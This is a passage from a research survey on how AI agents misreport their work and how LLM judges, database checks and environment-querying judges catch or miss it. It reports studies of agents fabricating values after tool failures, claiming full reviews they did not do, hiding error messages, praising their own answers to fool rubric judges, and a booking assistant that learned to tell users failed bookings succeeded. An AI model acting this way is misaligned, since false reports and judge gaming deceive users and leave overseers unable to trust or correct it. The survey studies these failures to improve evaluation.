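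Some false reports are surely unintentional, because an agent that doesn't notice a wrong value will pass it on. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Asking the agents to check each result made no difference, perhaps because a plausible value often gives no sign that it is wrong.

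Agents sometimes don't report even obvious failures. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, but gave it a tool that never returned a usable answer. When the tool reported an error, the model always admitted the failure. When the tool reported success but the value read "[REDACTED]", the model answered dishonestly 45.3% of the time, either stating a value anyway or inventing a reason for refusing.

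Across all types of failure, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest. Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED", and the rate fell to 0.87%. The model could evidently detect most of these failures when given a standard way to report them. This suggests that the dishonest answers came more likely from habit than from strategy, since a model hiding failures on purpose could have written "OK". The main experiment used only one model, although three others also gave fewer false answers when told to check the tool's result.

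*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that agents can learn to gloss over failures without intending to deceive. Training favors answers that look helpful and complete, while a failed tool often produces only a brief message that carries no penalty.

The results of OverclaimBench are harder to explain as errors. The agent's own record lists the files it opened, yet agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files can't explain this pattern. In some cases, the main agent may have unknowingly repeated a helper's false claim, but Claude Opus 5 and the GPT models made false claims in the main experiment without using helpers.

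This leaves habit and strategy as possible explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent and suggest two ways training might cause it, neither of which requires an agent that plans to deceive anyone. Graders may have rewarded reports that merely looked successful. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so nothing in training taught them to distinguish what they had done from what they reported when the work became tedious.

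There is little direct evidence that agents' false reports of success are strategic. In a September 2026 document on its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. But it also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. Finding no long-horizon deception doesn't settle whether false closing reports are strategic, because an agent can make a false claim at the end of a task without a long-term plan.

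Several experiments could help to separate the three explanations:

| Test | If it is error | If it is habit | If it is strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the failure impossible to overlook | false reports mostly disappear | many remain | many remain |
| Require a list of the files opened | the list contains mistakes | the list is correct and the false claim disappears | the list may be false too |
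| Tell the agent that somebody will check its report | little change | little change | fewer false reports |
| Look for agents that understate their work | about as common as overstating | rare | rare |

The agent should learn about the check after it finishes the work but before it writes the report, since otherwise it might work more carefully. The last test would need new data, because the judge in OverclaimBench never graded runs in which the agent had opened every file. The results therefore don't show whether any of those agents wrongly reported a gap.

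An agent's chain of thought can also help show whether a false report was strategic. If the agent notes that 59 files remain unread, considers how the user would react, and then claims to have read everything, the false claim was probably strategic. The absence of such a passage is weaker evidence of an honest mistake, because an agent doesn't have to write down everything that affects its report.

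## What judges miss when they see the reply, the steps or the end state

A real agent often makes several mistakes in one run, so it is hard to tell which ones a judge noticed. Advani hid parts of the runs from the judges but had no exact record of what went wrong in each run. Mohammadi avoided this problem by scripting correct runs and inserting one known mistake into a copy of each.

### One mistake at a time

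The runs take place at a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check whether the customer is eligible. It must then either refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and send a reply that claims only what the tools' responses support. The payment tool pays out even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, so the agent can break the procedure and still issue the right refund.

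A fixed script carries out these steps correctly. To create a faulty run, a program makes one edit to the script's commands and executes the edited list in a fresh copy of the support desk, so the tools' responses are genuine. Every faulty run therefore has a clean original to compare it with. Mohammadi created 50 runs with each of six faults and added 100 clean runs:

| Fault | Is the reply different? | Is the refund or escalation still right? |
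|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | yes |
| Requests the policy for an invented item | no | yes |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | in half of the runs |
| Refunds more than the authorized amount | no | no |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | yes | no |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | yes |

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024. As a reply-only judge, it received the request and the agent's reply. As a step judge, it also received every thought, command and tool response, with instructions to check each step against the procedure.

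Mohammadi calls the judge that sees only the reply the "outcome judge". The name is easy to misread, because this judge never sees the end state and so can't check how much money the customer received. A program that inspected the refund records would catch every wrong amount.

### Why a recall of 76% can mean nothing

The reply-only judge flagged 34% of the runs with a repeated lookup, 34% of those with an invented item, 74% of those without an eligibility check and 76% of those with a wrong amount. These four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean original, and the rates don't show that it detected the faults.

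Mohammadi's remedy is to subtract the flags on the clean originals:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the repeated lookups, the judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of the 50 originals, so Δ = 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. Δ is also 0 for the other three faults. The judge graded both runs in 151 pairs of faulty and original runs, and it gave both runs in each pair the same verdict, stated confidence and explanation, so it detected none of these faults.

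Recall ranged from 34% to 76% because the faults occur in different kinds of cases. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. An agent can refund the wrong amount only in a case with a refund, so recall for that fault was high.

Two months later, Mohammadi reran the judge with the same model and the same text, but with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The judge's recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, its flags on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23, and Δ stayed at 0.

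Grouping the faults by seriousness would also have been misleading. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of the others, so it would have seemed to notice the serious ones. After subtraction, these figures drop to 39 and 5 percentage points, and all of the remainder comes from the two faults that change the reply.

Recall can be very misleading. As a step judge, an even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, and its F1 score was 0.85 because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

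### What the steps reveal

Qwen2.5 14B, when it saw every step, flagged all 200 runs whose fault left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If only 5% of real runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's alarms would be false at that rate.

The same judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent ended its reply by claiming it had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, although no tool response mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found no problem with any of them and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. Its instructions required the reply to assert only what the tools' responses support. In at least 11 of the misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it.

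Whether the judge caught an invented promise depended almost entirely on the wording. The program added one of four such promises to the reply. The judge flagged the one offering a voucher as an apology in all 8 runs, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. Four promises are too few to estimate how often it would miss invented promises in general.

A program can check the steps too. Mohammadi wrote one with eight rules, such as requiring an eligibility check before any refund. For four of the fault types, it caught every faulty run, and it raised no false alarms. But it missed all the repeated lookups and invented promises, which its rules didn't cover. A ninth rule, which required the agent to follow the script's order of steps, caught all the repeated lookups. It also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the first eight rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated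 more than once.

### The view or the instruction?

The reply-only judge and the step judge differed in their instructions as well as their views. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations, after publishing predictions for the results. The table gives Δ for the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged:

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
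| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped when the judge could not see the steps. (The −0.01 comes from slight randomness in how the software ran the model.) With the steps, it caught most of the faults even when told to report only problems that the reply gave it reason to suspect. It flagged all 100 refunds with a missing check or a wrong amount, 32 of the 50 requests for an invented item and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The instruction to check each step therefore mattered only for the two faults that did no damage to the refund.

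For invented promises, Δ stayed between 0.14 and 0.26 in all four combinations, so neither the wider view nor the stricter instruction solved that problem for this model.

The result for the reply-only view holds for any model, but the other numbers come from one simulated support desk and two small models that are old by late-2026 standards. A scripted agent also makes the step judge's job easier. In the runs with a wrong amount, for example, the reply still states the authorized amount, so the judge can notice a contradiction that a real agent's reply might not contain.

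In a small test with a real agent, Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 cases, and the rules flagged 13 of its runs, all because it had stopped too early. The step judge caught only 6 of the 13. The reply-only judge caught 11, but it also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step judge. In the 7 runs that the step judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and wrote a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved.

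Showing a judge more evidence doesn't always help. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested a judge that read the full transcripts of agents' runs and missed 12 of 27 safety violations. When the judge also received the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, where it had raised none before. The list of 27 includes only violations that programs had found, so the comparison can't show what the programs missed.

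### How a database check works

In Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the reward doesn't depend on any judge's impression. A language model plays the customer, following a hidden instruction, and the agent serves the customer with tools that read and change a company's database. When the conversation ends, a program computes

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would produce, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required pieces of text.

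In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to register the return of the bottle with the right payment method, and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", the savings from the two options. The rest of its wording doesn't affect the result.

This only works if each task has exactly one correct outcome. The team therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with low success rates for ambiguous instructions.

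Yao and colleagues themselves warn that an agent may earn the full reward without properly succeeding. An agent that registers the return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the company's policy but still leaves the database correct. The text check confirms that a required number appears somewhere in the messages, but not that the rest of what they say is true. When the right response is to refuse a request, the database should stay as it was, so the agent can tell the customer almost anything and still pass. At the refund desk, a check of the final refund or escalation would catch the 125 faulty runs with a wrong outcome but miss the other 175.

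### Successes that conceal a violation

Cao and colleagues call such cases "corrupt success". They had GPT-5 judge the τ-bench runs of three agents, with the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript in view. A run keeps its success only if it also passes six tests:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success, and each I is 1 if the run passes that test. A single failed test makes U′ zero. Four of the tests check whether the agent's actions follow the policy, whether its statements about the policy are accurate, whether the data it reports matches what its tools returned, and whether it did what it says it did. The other two check whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

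| Agent | Retail success | Without violations | Airline success | Without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest share of successes that included a violation, and Mistral-Large-3 had the highest, at 78% on airline tasks (1 − 9/40). In retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking also moves ahead of Mistral-Large-3 under the stricter count.

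Many of the violations are false statements rather than skipped steps. In the airline runs, wrong claims about policy or data make up about 65% of the errors for Kimi-K2-Thinking, 55% for Mistral-Large-3 and 35% for GPT-5. In one run, Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flight but told the customer that it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

In another run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The GPT-5 agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but wrote "Gold member" in its summary when it transferred the case to a human employee. The agent left the database unchanged, as it should have, so the run earned the full reward. The employee might well have granted compensation because of that summary.

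The team's manual review confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags on each agent's airline successes, which is good evidence that the flagged runs contain violations. But it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, since nobody reviewed the unflagged successes in the same way. That matters when comparing agents, because GPT-5 was both the judge and the agent with the lowest violation rate. The count also treats every violation alike. Telling a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be changed, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade is possible, cancels a success just as a wrong charge does.

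A database check can also penalize good service. One simulated customer wanted to cancel a non-refundable ticket because of a family emergency. The agent correctly refused, then offered a new flight, and the customer accepted. The acceptance message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent couldn't book the flight. It received the full reward only because it made no booking. The task's designers hadn't foreseen one, and any change to the database would have counted as a failure.

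### Successes that leave no visible trace

Judges of smartphone agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a run that succeeded. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 apps and had people label each as a success or a failure. The judges agreed with these labels 76% to 91% of the time across six judging methods and five underlying models.

To find out what makes a run hard to judge, the team took the five methods adapted from earlier benchmarks and looked for runs that at least four of them got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the judges had rejected a real success. The causes were:

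- In 12 runs, the judges relied too much on the last screen. One agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, so the folder wasn't visible at the end.
- In 9 runs, they demanded more than the task did, such as a sent message when the user had only asked to start a chat.
- In 7 runs, the change never appeared on any screen. One agent added songs to a music queue through a menu but never opened the queue.
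- In 2 runs, no screen confirmed an important action, such as switching an account to private.

The pattern reversed with Qwen2.5-VL, an older open model. Of 78 such runs, the judges wrongly passed 71 and rejected 7, only one of them because of an invisible change. Invisible changes are therefore a fairly small source of error, and how a judge handles them depends on the model.

The human labelers worked from the same recordings and still counted the music queue as a success, presumably because they inferred it from the agent's taps. The judges that received the full record could have done the same, but such inferences can be wrong. In another run, the agent typed the right text into a note and never saved it. The judges saw the text on the screen and passed the run, although the file didn't exist. Inspecting the phone afterwards would settle both cases.

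The agent's own reasoning added little in this setting. With three screenshots in view, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and left Qwen2.5-VL's unchanged.

The team also trained a smartphone agent with rewards from different sources. On the easier tasks, the agent reached a success rate of 54.6% when the rewards came from a program that checked the phone's state, and between 39.9% and 45.4% when they came from an LLM judge that was shown the screens. The program also did the final grading, which favors the agent trained with it. Two of the judges were equally accurate, but one passed more failed runs, and the agent trained with that judge had a slightly lower peak success rate (39.9% against 42.6%). But the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so this is only weak evidence that wrongly passed runs harm training more than wrongly rejected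 ones.

### Which view catches which wrong

The table combines these results. "Yes" means that the view contains the necessary evidence, which doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it.

| What went wrong | Request and reply | Steps | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a required check, but the result is right | no | yes | no |
| The agent refunded the wrong amount and sent a normal reply | no | yes | yes |
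| The agent stopped early | often | yes | yes |
| The reply contains a false promise | rarely | yes, but judges may overlook it | no, if the database is otherwise right |
| The agent never saved its work | no | sometimes | yes |

A judge cannot check a promise from the reply alone. If the agent says it credited a voucher, the reply shows what the customer expects, and the account shows whether the voucher exists. A program that only compares the final database with the correct one does not check what the agent told the customer.

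### Judges that query the environment

A judge with tools can look up whatever it wasn't shown. This includes the state of the environment and what You et al. describe as outside knowledge, such as whether a recommended drug dose matches current guidelines.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much such access helps. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks that involved web research, files, databases and office software. For all but the web research, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the environment as the agent had left it, and let the judge explore it. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the same models without and with tools:

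| Tasks | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45 → 76 | 58 → 83 |
| Files | 60 → 68 | 60 → 73 |
| Databases | 66 → 67 | 66 → 73 |
| All tasks | 59 → 72 | 64 → 77 |

Tools helped both models on every type of task, but much less on database tasks than on presentations. This may be because the record of a database task already contains the exact commands and responses, while a list of clicks shows little about how a slide looks.

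Shi and colleagues also write that their judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, but their averages don't quite support this. Without tools, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75, which is higher than GPT-5-mini and only slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, both of which had tools. A stronger model can apparently partly make up for the lack of tools.

Longer reasoning was not a reliable substitute for inspecting the environment. GPT-5-mini's score rose from 72 to 76 when it reasoned for longer, but fell to 74 at the highest reasoning setting. More rounds of interaction with the environment raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on every type of task tested.

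You et al. found less consistent gains when they compared five judges that use tools or divide the work among several models. But the three benchmarks mainly test which of two answers people prefer, so they give judges limited opportunity to benefit from gathering evidence.

Looking things up takes time, so some judges do it only when necessary. The judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the run, goes back to earlier screenshots if these aren't enough to decide, and queries the system's hidden state only as a last resort. Sun and colleagues trained a judge to decide when to look further. It lists what must be true for the task to count as done and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the items don't support a verdict, it sends a second model into the live environment to investigate the unresolved ones. The training rewards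 depend on whether the verdict is correct and on how the judge uses the second model.

A judge that looks things up also depends on the quality of what it finds. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if the technical standards cited in an answer were still in force. When given the relevant line from a correct register, four recent models each caught 47 or 48 of 48 faults. GPT-5.5's false alarms on old but still valid standards fell from 8 out of 48 to none. In effect, the judges repeated what the register contained. The paper also measures the errors that result when entries are missing from the register.

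## How training against a judge produces favorable self-description

Most of the judges described so far graded finished runs. An agent trained on a judge's verdicts repeatedly encounters the same mistakes by the judge and can learn to exploit them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what this training produces when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

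### An evaluator who has to guess

The paper analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. It trains an agent much as Motif did, with a reward model learned from comparisons, except that people make the comparisons instead of Llama 2. Earlier theory assumed that the people see everything that happened. In the new model, the evaluator sees only a view v of the run, such as a log file, and has to guess which run produced it. In the notation of the server example, the view gets the score

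J(v) = Σ B(s | v) · U(s).

Here s is a run that might have produced the view v, B(s | v) is how likely the evaluator thinks s is after seeing v, and U(s) is the true value of s. The sum is the value the evaluator expects after seeing v. The evaluator's choices are noisy but favor whichever run seems better. The formula could also describe an LLM judge, since it doesn't require the evaluator to be human.

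If J exceeds U for a run, the evaluator overestimates it by the difference, and if U exceeds J, the evaluator underestimates it. Lang and colleagues compare the behavior with the highest average J, which training would select, with the behavior that is truly best. They define two ways in which the selected behavior can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation means that the agent's average score is higher than that of the best behavior, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
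- Overjustification means that the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but its runs are truly worth less. The agent pays a real cost to look good.

Under the main theorem, if no truly best behavior gets the top score, the behavior that training selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that a given run always produces the same view, that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, that its designers treat the evaluator as seeing everything, and that training finds the highest-scoring behavior.

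For every run, J − U equals the overestimation minus the underestimation. The selected behavior has a higher average J and a lower average U than the best one, so its average J − U must be larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher J is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower U is overjustification.

An agent can be "deceptive" in Lang and colleagues' sense without having a plan. They count the higher training score as the goal, so even a system with no concept of an evaluator can meet the definition. They also note that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would score it correctly on average, even without seeing the runs. Systematic scoring errors come from wrong beliefs about the agent, and training can make an evaluator's beliefs outdated by changing how the agent behaves.

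### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. The drivers always install, which adds 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

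If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, either the agent never tried to install CUDA or it hid a failure. An evaluator who considers both equally likely would value this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that suppresses errors seems to earn an average of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 points, but its true average is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0. An agent that logs its errors earns an average of 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly.

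The table also covers a second case, in which CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure:

| After installing the drivers | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
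| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the agent that hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator might not prevent this. Hiding scores higher until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure, because an open failure certainly counts as −4, while silence might not mean a failure.

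In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an agent that attempts and fully logs an installation it will probably fail, because this proves that it isn't hiding anything. The agent loses 3.5 points through this overjustification.

Another example in the paper shows that too much trust is also a problem. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. NumPy shows no message when it installs successfully. The agent can turn on a long log to prove that the installation succeeded, but the evaluator would rather not read it. A skeptical evaluator gets the long log anyway, while a trusting one gets an agent that never installs NumPy, because the silence looks like success. If the NumPy installation succeeds half the time and the long log lowers the agent's score by 1 point,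 the agent stops installing NumPy once the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success.

Lang and colleagues also ran the training with simulated evaluators who held exactly these beliefs. The agent's behavior changed where the formulas predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that people or LLM judges form beliefs this way. Adjusting the reward model for what the evaluator could see and believed led to the best behavior in three of four tests, though the team attributes one of those results to luck. Making this adjustment outside a simulation would require first finding out what the evaluator believes.

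The theory assumes that the evaluator's view depends only on the state of the environment, and Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out agents that tell the evaluator how things went. The theorem covers these agents too if their messages are counted as part of the state. In practice, an agent may learn to send a false message more easily than to doctor a log, since it only has to write a different sentence.

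### Which mistakes an agent finds

The theorem describes the result of a completed search, but real training covers only what the agent happens to do. An agent that never hides an error message can't earn a reward for hiding one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses this to predict which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first.

Their measure, exposure, is the number of responses per training step that should earn a reward for a given flaw:

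exposure = N × propensity × false positive rate

N is the number of responses per step, 256 in the experiments. Propensity is how often the model shows the behavior before this training begins. The false positive rate is how often the judge accepts that behavior as a correct answer.

In one of their runs, 2.13% of the model's responses contained a certain unsupported claim that the answer was correct, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. A different unsupported claim appeared in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The first claim's exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 and the second's was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4, so the first collected rewards more than twice as fast. Each reward made it more common, which widened its lead. It took hold at step 60, within the range that the team had predicted before training (steps 44 to 153). An audit of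 the judge alone would have ranked the second claim as the bigger danger, because the judge accepted it more often.

### Thirty-six training runs

In these experiments, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solves math problems with whole-number answers. A judge compares each answer with the correct one, and its verdict is the only reward. A separate program also checks whether the answer is correct, but its result does not affect the reward. The experiments cover 14 known patterns that some judges accept although they contain no solution. Some are meaningless fragments, and others are claims that the answer is correct.

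The original model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to pick them up. The team therefore first trained the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated between three versions of the model, so the same flaw in the same judge could start out rare in one run and common in another.

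The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, including three control runs without seeding. The model exploited the judge in 12 runs. The team counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers showing it had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks. In all 12 runs, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of them and the highest propensity in only 2.

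A judge's accuracy on normal responses did not predict whether the model being trained would exploit it. Two of the judges were versions of the same model, one of them fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on normal responses (97.9% against 93.3%), but it was also much more likely to accept two of the patterns. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the other version in one. The patterns almost never occur in normal responses, so they barely affect accuracy there. A third judge accepted almost none of the patterns, and the model did not exploit it in any run.

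Most of the winning patterns had been seeded heavily, so the team did six more runs with lighter seeding. In each, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common but the judge accepted the other more often, and the more common pattern won in all six runs.

Blocking a known flaw delayed the problem only slightly. In two runs, the team repeated the training with a rule that rejected the pattern that had taken over before. A different pattern took over instead, 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

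Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Early in training, a pattern competes mainly with ordinary attempts, so how often the model tries it matters a lot. Once the first pattern fills most of the responses, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still gain. An agent's exploits can therefore become more effective as training goes on, even if the judge doesn't change.

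### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. The original model had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes success on a hard problem count for more. The model answers each problem eight times. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers and gives each of them a reward of 1, an accepted answer has an advantage of

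√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, a bluff that gets past the judge may be the only accepted answer in its group, and training then reinforces it as strongly as it would a rare correct answer. In the runs, the judges that the model could exploit accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted bluff counted about 2.6 times as much on the hard ones.

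Training also favors bluffs more on hard problems, because honest attempts succeed less often there. If the judge accepts a bluff 60% of the time, the bluff does far better than an honest attempt with a 20% chance on a hard problem, but slightly worse than one with a 65% chance on an easy problem, where training would make the bluff rarer. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that subtracts the acceptance rate of ordinary answers from that of answers with the pattern. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (an AUROC of 0.993 against 0.974). The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

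### From math answers to agents' reports

These runs trained one small model for 300 steps on math answers, with flaws that the researchers had planted. The model took no actions that it could have described, so any conclusion about agents that report on their work is an argument by analogy.

The basic condition still applies, because this kind of training can reinforce a false report only if the agent writes it and the judge accepts it. Agents write such reports without seeding. Advani found false successes in about 6% of all customer-service runs, and GPT-4o passed 29% of failed web runs in *Gaming the Judge*. If both figures held for an agent that trains on 256 runs per step, about 15 runs would be false successes and the judge would reward four or five of those. No pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.9. The two figures come from different tasks, so this estimate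 shows only that false reports are common enough to matter.

The effect of difficulty probably applies to agents too. Long tasks that an agent rarely succeeds at resemble the hard problems, and a run with a convincing false report could be the only one in its group to earn a reward there.

The analogy is weaker for what the agent learns. A bluff in the math experiment replaces the whole answer, while a closing report is a few sentences at the end of a long run. Training usually spreads one reward over the entire run, so an accepted false report also reinforces the sloppy work before it, and an accepted true report reinforces good work. Training may improve both the agent's work and its bluffing, which would make the bluffing harder to notice.

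If a judge rejects every false report but also gives no reward for admitting a failure, the agent still has no reason to admit one. Advani's judges were worse, because they usually rated false claims of success above admitted failures. Smyth and colleagues didn't test whether training on such verdicts causes false reports, but they cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

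### Models that learned to praise their answers

The clearest example of a model learning favorable self-description comes from written answers. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions, using an LLM judge that scored each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria. In one version, a model first imitated answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. It then trained on the judge's scores.

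As this training went on, the model increasingly wrote about its answers instead of answering. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses for mentioning the rubric or describing themselves as correct, well structured or long enough. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to another model's response, which contained actual formulas.

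The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could evidently recognize much of what was missing once it had that instruction. But the instruction was added after training, so the result doesn't show how a model would adapt to a judge that had it from the start.

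A second model was prepared differently before it trained on the same judge's verdicts. It wrote its own answers while the larger model, which could see the rubric, corrected its choice of words at each point. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and its score hardly changed after regrading (0.894 to 0.889). Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model had picked up claims of compliance from the answers it imitated, and that the judge's rewards then amplified them. The result is consistent with an effect of exposure, since the two models had the same judge but different starting habits, although their preparation also differed in other ways.

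The first method was unsafe even without the instruction to maximize the score. In a separate run that omitted the instruction, the model learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain.

Other projects have reported similar behavior. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that looked for defects in software and adapted to the judge's preferred phrasing. Its score rose, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) warns that a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent could similarly insert praise for its own prediction into the predicted text.

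### A booking assistant that learned to lie

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to an agent that reports on its actions. A simulated user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the tool calls, and gives a thumbs up or down. The assistant is trained on this feedback over several rounds. Both the assistant and the user are Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

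The user tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant stopped mentioning it and learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it asked for more information as if the error had never happened, or questioned whether the user should travel. The original model had shown almost none of this behavior, and Williams and colleagues had not given it any examples.

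This is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, and here the agent's own words are the misleading part of what the evaluator sees. It also shows that false reports can spread without being seeded, unlike the patterns in the math experiment. One likely reason is that the user couldn't check the claim and so nearly always believed it. Another is that every booking failed, so only a false or evasive message could please the user. An agent that sometimes succeeded could earn the same reward honestly.

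The team then used a second LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. The assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. As in the math runs with a blocked pattern, closing off one exploit led to another. The new exploit was also harder to recognize as one, since raising doubts about a trip can be good advice.

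This experiment used simulated users whose feedback was deliberately easy to exploit. However, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

### Training on whole trajectories

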